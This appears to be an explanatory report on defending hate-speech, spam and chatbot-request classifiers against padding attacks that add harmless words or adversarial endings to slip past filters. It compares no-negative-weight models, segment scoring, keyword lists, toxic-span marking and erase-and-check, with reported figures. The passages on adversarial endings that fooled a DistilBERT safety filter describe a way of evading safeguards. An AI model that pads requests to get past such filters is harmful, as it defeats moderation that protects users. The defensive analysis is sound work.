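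If the weight for "love" is 0 instead of −2.5, the invented classifier still gives "I hate you love" a score of 0.88, and adding more friendly words would not lower it. However, "don't" can't have a negative weight either, so "I don't hate you" also scores at least 0.88. Friendly messages get higher scores too, with "I love you" rising from 0.05 to 0.38.

Training changes little. Fleshman and colleagues describe adjusting the weights as usual and resetting any negative weight to zero after each step. Harmless messages still affect the trained classifier because they help set the bias. The bias has to be negative, or even an empty message would score at least 0.5.

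The guarantee depends on the features as well as the weights. If a model averages its word weights, adding neutral words to a hostile message still lowers the score, even when no weight is negative. A model that uses word pairs fails in fewer cases. Adding words before or after "I hate you" leaves the pair "hate you" intact, but inserting a word between "hate" and "you" breaks the pair and can lower the score.

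Fleshman and colleagues found a less obvious gap in a neural network that detects malicious programs. Adding harmless material got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past a version without negative weights. In theory, none should have got past the second version, but the network filled the unused space after a short file with a special marker, which it had learned to treat as a slight sign of malice. The added material replaced some of these markers and so removed evidence against the file.

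A transformer would need more than a final layer without negative weights, because an added word can change the features that the earlier layers compute for all the other words. In models with several classes, the probabilities usually have to add up to 1, so added words can also lower the probability of hate speech by raising that of another class.

### What the constraint cost a spam filter

Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on two public collections of email, with 37,822 messages from 2006 and 75,419 from 2007. About two thirds of each collection was spam. They trained one logistic regression model that allowed negative weights and one that didn't, both using the presence or absence of the 10,000 most common words. They assumed that the spammer knew every weight and could add the most helpful words.

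| Emails | Negative weights allowed? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Added words that got all the spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Yes | 96.5% | 0.974 | 0.993 | 7 |
| 2006 | No | 82.6% | 0.912 | 0.820 | no number is enough |
| 2007 | Yes | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 4 |
| 2007 | No | 93.6% | 0.962 | 0.940 | no number is enough |

The accuracy, precision and recall are for unaltered email. On the 2006 emails, the constraint raised the number of missed spam messages from 7 to 180 per 1,000. The precision and recall figures also imply that it roughly tripled false alarms. Ordinary words evidently help a filter recognise legitimate email, and the constrained filter can't use them for that.

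Whether this is a good trade depends on how much spam is padded. If spammers pad a share s of the 2006 spam with the right seven words, the ordinary filter catches 0.993 × (1 − s) of it. The constrained filter catches 0.820 of it regardless of s, so it catches more when s is above 1 − 0.820 / 0.993, or about 17%. For the 2007 emails, the break-even point is about 6%. These calculations leave out the extra false alarms. The corresponding share for hateful comments is unknown.

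Fleshman and colleagues suggest running both models and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack. That might work against a spam campaign that sends thousands of similar emails, but one padded insult in a comment section would probably not trigger the switch.

### Scoring a message in parts

Segment scoring keeps the negative weights, but the classifier scores each part of a message separately, so words in one part don't affect another part's score. It flags the whole message if it flags any part.

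If the words of the second sentence in "I hate you. It is a lovely morning." have a total weight of −2.5, the invented classifier gives the whole message a score of 0.38. If it scores the sentences separately, the second gets 0.03 but the first gets 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the message is flagged. Adding more sentences cannot change the first one's score as long as the program still splits the text in the right place. But splitting by sentence doesn't help with "I hate you love", which is a single sentence.

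Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, built a spam filter on this principle. Multiple-instance learning treats each email as a collection of parts, and assumes that an email is spam if at least one part is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the individual parts are spam, then:

P(email is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

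Training adjusts the word weights until these combined probabilities fit the labels of whole emails, so nobody has to label the parts. This would suit toxicity data, which usually has labels only for whole messages.

The researchers sorted 36,674 emails from 2006 by date, divided them into eleven sets, and trained each filter on one set before testing it on the next. They added up to 500 words typical of legitimate email to half the spam in each test set. For each test, they set the threshold so that precision was 0.9 and measured recall.

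| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam | Rough recall on the altered half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole email | 0.984 | 0.500 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, whole email | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.15 |
| Multiple-instance, email cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.37 |
| Multiple-instance, words grouped by type | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.89 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes each filter still caught the unaltered spam as well as before. The middle column can be misleading, since Naive Bayes has a recall of 0.500 there but, by this estimate, caught almost none of the altered emails.

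Cutting each email in half helped only moderately, because with enough added words, both halves contained more legitimate-looking words than spam-like ones. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 words through the email instead of putting them at the end, recall fell further, from 0.673 to 0.506. Two other ways of dividing the emails, which compared each email with average spam and average legitimate email, reached recall of only 0.607 and 0.565.

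The most successful version sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, instead of dividing the text by position, and treated each group as a part. The added words mostly went into the legitimate-looking group, where they couldn't offset the spam-like words. But when the researchers added every legitimate-looking word in the filter's vocabulary to all of the spam, this version's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. Logistic regression did far worse, with a recall of 0.057, but the researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

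They also tried logistic regression with only the spam-like words, which is close to a monotone classifier. Added words had no effect on it, but its recall never rose above 0.723. The grouped version did better on ordinary spam because it could still learn from the other words.

A 2025 review of spam research by Hotoğlu and colleagues describes two studies in which multiple-instance learning resisted added words better than standard methods. The same three researchers wrote both, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. In *LongGuard* (2026), language models caught more harmful passages once the neutral filler was removed, which provides some indirect support. Scoring a long text in parts would have a similar effect if the harmful passage had a part to itself, but in practice the program would have to divide the text without information about where the passage began and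 ended.

### What splitting costs

Each extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless message with 20 segments is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182, or 18.2%

To bring this back down to 1%, the developer would need a per-segment error rate of about 0.05%. That would require a higher threshold, so the classifier would miss more real abuse. The errors in a real message are unlikely to be independent, because its sentences share a writer and a subject. If false alarms tend to occur in the same messages, fewer than 18.2% of the long messages will be affected.

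Splitting can also separate a quotation from its condemnation, as in this invented message:

"My uncle came to dinner. He said '[IDENTITY] are disgusting.' I told him that was cruel."

A classifier that scores each sentence separately scores the second one without the writer's objection. Scoring overlapping pairs of sentences doesn't solve this. The second and third sentences together make the writer's view clear, but the first and second don't, and one flagged pair is enough to flag the message. Longer segments keep more of the context, but they also leave more room for harmless words that lower the score.

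Splitting a text into sentences can also hide hate. In "My new neighbours are [IDENTITY]. People like that are vermin", the second sentence is hostile on its own, but only the first identifies the protected group. A hate speech classifier that scores each sentence separately might miss the hate, although a toxicity classifier should still flag the second sentence.

### Looking only for hateful words

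Gröndahl and colleagues suggest reconsidering keyword methods, which are an extreme kind of monotone classifier. A keyword filter behaves like a classifier with a bias of −5, a weight of 10 for every listed word and a weight of 0 for every other word. One listed word raises z to 5, which gives a score of 0.99, and adding more words cannot lower it.

Gröndahl and colleagues did not test this suggestion, and they acknowledge that in earlier studies word lists alone performed worse than short word sequences. A list can't recognise hate that uses only ordinary words. The researchers also advise trying methods that ignore curse words that occur alone. A list built that way would raise fewer false alarms, but someone would have to decide which words indicate hate in almost any sentence.

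A learned monotone classifier is more flexible than a list. It can give a strongly hostile word a large weight and an ambiguous one a small weight, so several ambiguous words together can trigger a flag.

### Marking the toxic words

A model can instead learn to mark the words that make a message toxic. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 91 teams tried this. The organisers used 10,629 posts that most raters had already judged toxic, and asked further raters to highlight the parts responsible. A character counted as toxic if most of a post's raters had highlighted it. For each post, the organisers calculated an F1 score for how well the characters a system marked matched the toxic ones, then averaged the scores.

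| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Best entry, three BERT-based models that voted | 70.8% |
| Word list built from the training posts | 65.0% |
| Random marking | 12.2% |

The word list contained words that raters had often highlighted and that rarely appeared elsewhere. It scored within six points of the best entry, probably because most of the highlighted passages in the training data were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". Disagreement among raters also limits how high a score can be. On a sample of 35 posts, their agreement was 0.61 out of a possible 1.

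A site could use such a model as a toxicity classifier by flagging any message with a marked word. Friendly words would then not directly affect the result. A rule based on the share of toxic text would be easy to defeat by adding words, because that share is already small. In the test posts, the highlighted passages averaged about 8 characters and the posts 186. But a BERT-based model uses the context to classify each word, so added words could still cause it to leave an insult unmarked. The word list would not have that weakness, since it ignores context.

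The competition doesn't show how many false alarms this rule would cause, because every post was toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues note that a harmless post may contain words that count as toxic elsewhere, for example when it quotes an insult. Conversely, the raters' highlights produced no toxic passage in the toxic post "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", so even a system that matched them perfectly would miss it.

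Some of the teams found toxic words by removing words from a post and checking how a toxicity classifier's score changed. Removing words can also reveal an attack that padding has hidden.

### Checking the text with its ending removed

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure called erase-and-check for detecting harmful requests to chatbots. It works with any filter that labels a text harmful or safe. The developer chooses d, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to erase. The procedure checks the full text, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, checking the remaining text after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure flags the original text.

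If the filter flags a text P, the procedure is guaranteed to flag P with any ending of up to d tokens added. This is because one of the versions the procedure checks is the padded text with exactly those added tokens removed, which is P.

The proof holds whether the words in the ending are friendly, neutral or anything else, and it applies to transformers as well as to simple models. For "I hate you love", removing the last word leaves "I hate you", which the invented classifier scores at 0.88. The guarantee doesn't improve the filter itself. If the filter catches 92% of harmful texts without padding, the procedure is guaranteed to catch at least 92% of them after padding, but it may still miss the other 8%.

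The basic version protects only against additions of up to d tokens at the end of the text. A limit of 20 would cover a short remark about the weather but not several long sentences. Kumar and colleagues also describe versions that protect against one added block anywhere in the text, or against separate tokens scattered through it, but these need many more checks. The numbers below are for a padded message of 50 tokens.

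| What the procedure erases | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens from the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 811 |
| Any 3 tokens or fewer | 20,876 |
| Any 6 tokens or fewer | about 18 million |

With a small DistilBERT model as the filter, the block version averaged 0.30 seconds per request on one graphics processor when it could erase 20 tokens, and 0.02 seconds when it erased none. The version for scattered tokens took 28 seconds when it could erase up to six, so a large platform could hardly run it on every comment.

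More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If 21 checks each had an independent 1% error rate, they would wrongly flag 19% of harmless texts. The measured rates were much lower when the procedure erased endings. It mislabelled at most about 3% of safe requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 2% with DistilBERT. The shortened versions of a text are nearly identical, so a filter tends to be right or wrong about all of them together. The researchers had also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe requests, which taught it not to flag fragments.

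Wrongly flagging even 2% of harmless posts would be a lot on social media. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets are hateful. At that rate, a classifier that caught every hateful tweet and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 tweets, and only about one in eight flagged tweets would be hateful. The classifier might do worse in practice. DistilBERT recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test, but few hate speech classifiers are that accurate on real comments.

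Kumar and colleagues also tested methods that need less computation but have no guarantee. They added endings of up to 20 tokens to harmful requests, designed to make DistilBERT label them as safe. With the longest endings, DistilBERT alone caught none of the requests. Checking a random 30% of each request's shortened versions raised this to over 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per request. If DistilBERT could recognise only the exact original request, this would have caught about 30%, so removing part of the ending must often have been enough. A second method repeatedly removed the token whose removal most increased the harmful score. After nine rounds it caught over 94% of harmful requests and mislabelled fewer than 4% of safe ones.

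### Why a full guarantee rules out negation

Adding "I don't think that" to the front of the hateful sentence "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" turns it into a denial. If added words can never stop a classifier from flagging a hateful sentence, it must flag the denial too, however well it is trained. A classifier that gets both sentences right has to let some added words lower its score.

Limiting the guarantee to additions at the end avoids part of the problem. Erasing the end of the denial never removes "I don't think that", so a good filter would not flag the sentence. But in "'[IDENTITY] are disgusting' is a cruel thing to say", the condemnation comes at the end, so removing the last six words leaves only the attack, and the procedure flags the message.

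A developer could also make an exception for certain combinations of words. Suppose the constrained version of the invented classifier has one negative weight, −2.5 for the pair "don't hate". "I don't hate you" then scores 0.38, and single friendly words still can't lower the score of "I hate you". But someone could exploit the exception by writing "I hate you. I don't hate pizza", which contains the same pair and also scores 0.38. Scoring the two sentences separately would prevent this, but splitting also causes false alarms.

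### Comparing the designs

| Design | Guarantee against padding | Denials and condemnations | False alarms | Computing cost | Material in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative word weights | Covers any added words | Cannot lower the score | Roughly tripled on the 2006 emails | Very low | Spam and malware |
| Segment scoring | Covers added sentences, if the split is right | Lost if they fall in another segment | Increase with the number of segments | One check per segment | Spam |
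| Keyword list | Covers any added words | No effect | Likely for quotations and harmless uses of listed words | Very low | None for padding |
| Marking toxic words with a transformer | None | Depend on the model | Not measured on harmless posts | One check | Toxic posts without padding |
| Erasing endings | Covers endings up to a set length | Work before the attack but not after it | 2% to 3% of safe requests | One check per erased token, plus one | Requests to chatbots |

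None of these experiments tested a design on padded hate speech. Spam filtering is a reasonable comparison for the effect of added words, but a poor one for false alarms. Few legitimate emails quote an advertisement to condemn it, whereas people often quote abuse to report it or argue against it. A hate speech classifier built this way may therefore raise more false alarms than the table shows.

False alarms would do less harm if one of these designs were used only to select messages for review. The program would flag every message with a hostile part, and a language model or human moderator who can understand the whole message would make the final decision. Padding might fool a language model at this second stage. It is much less likely to fool a human moderator, but moderators have limited time. At the 18.2% rate in the earlier example, the program would send them 1,820 of every 10,000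 harmless messages with 20 segments.
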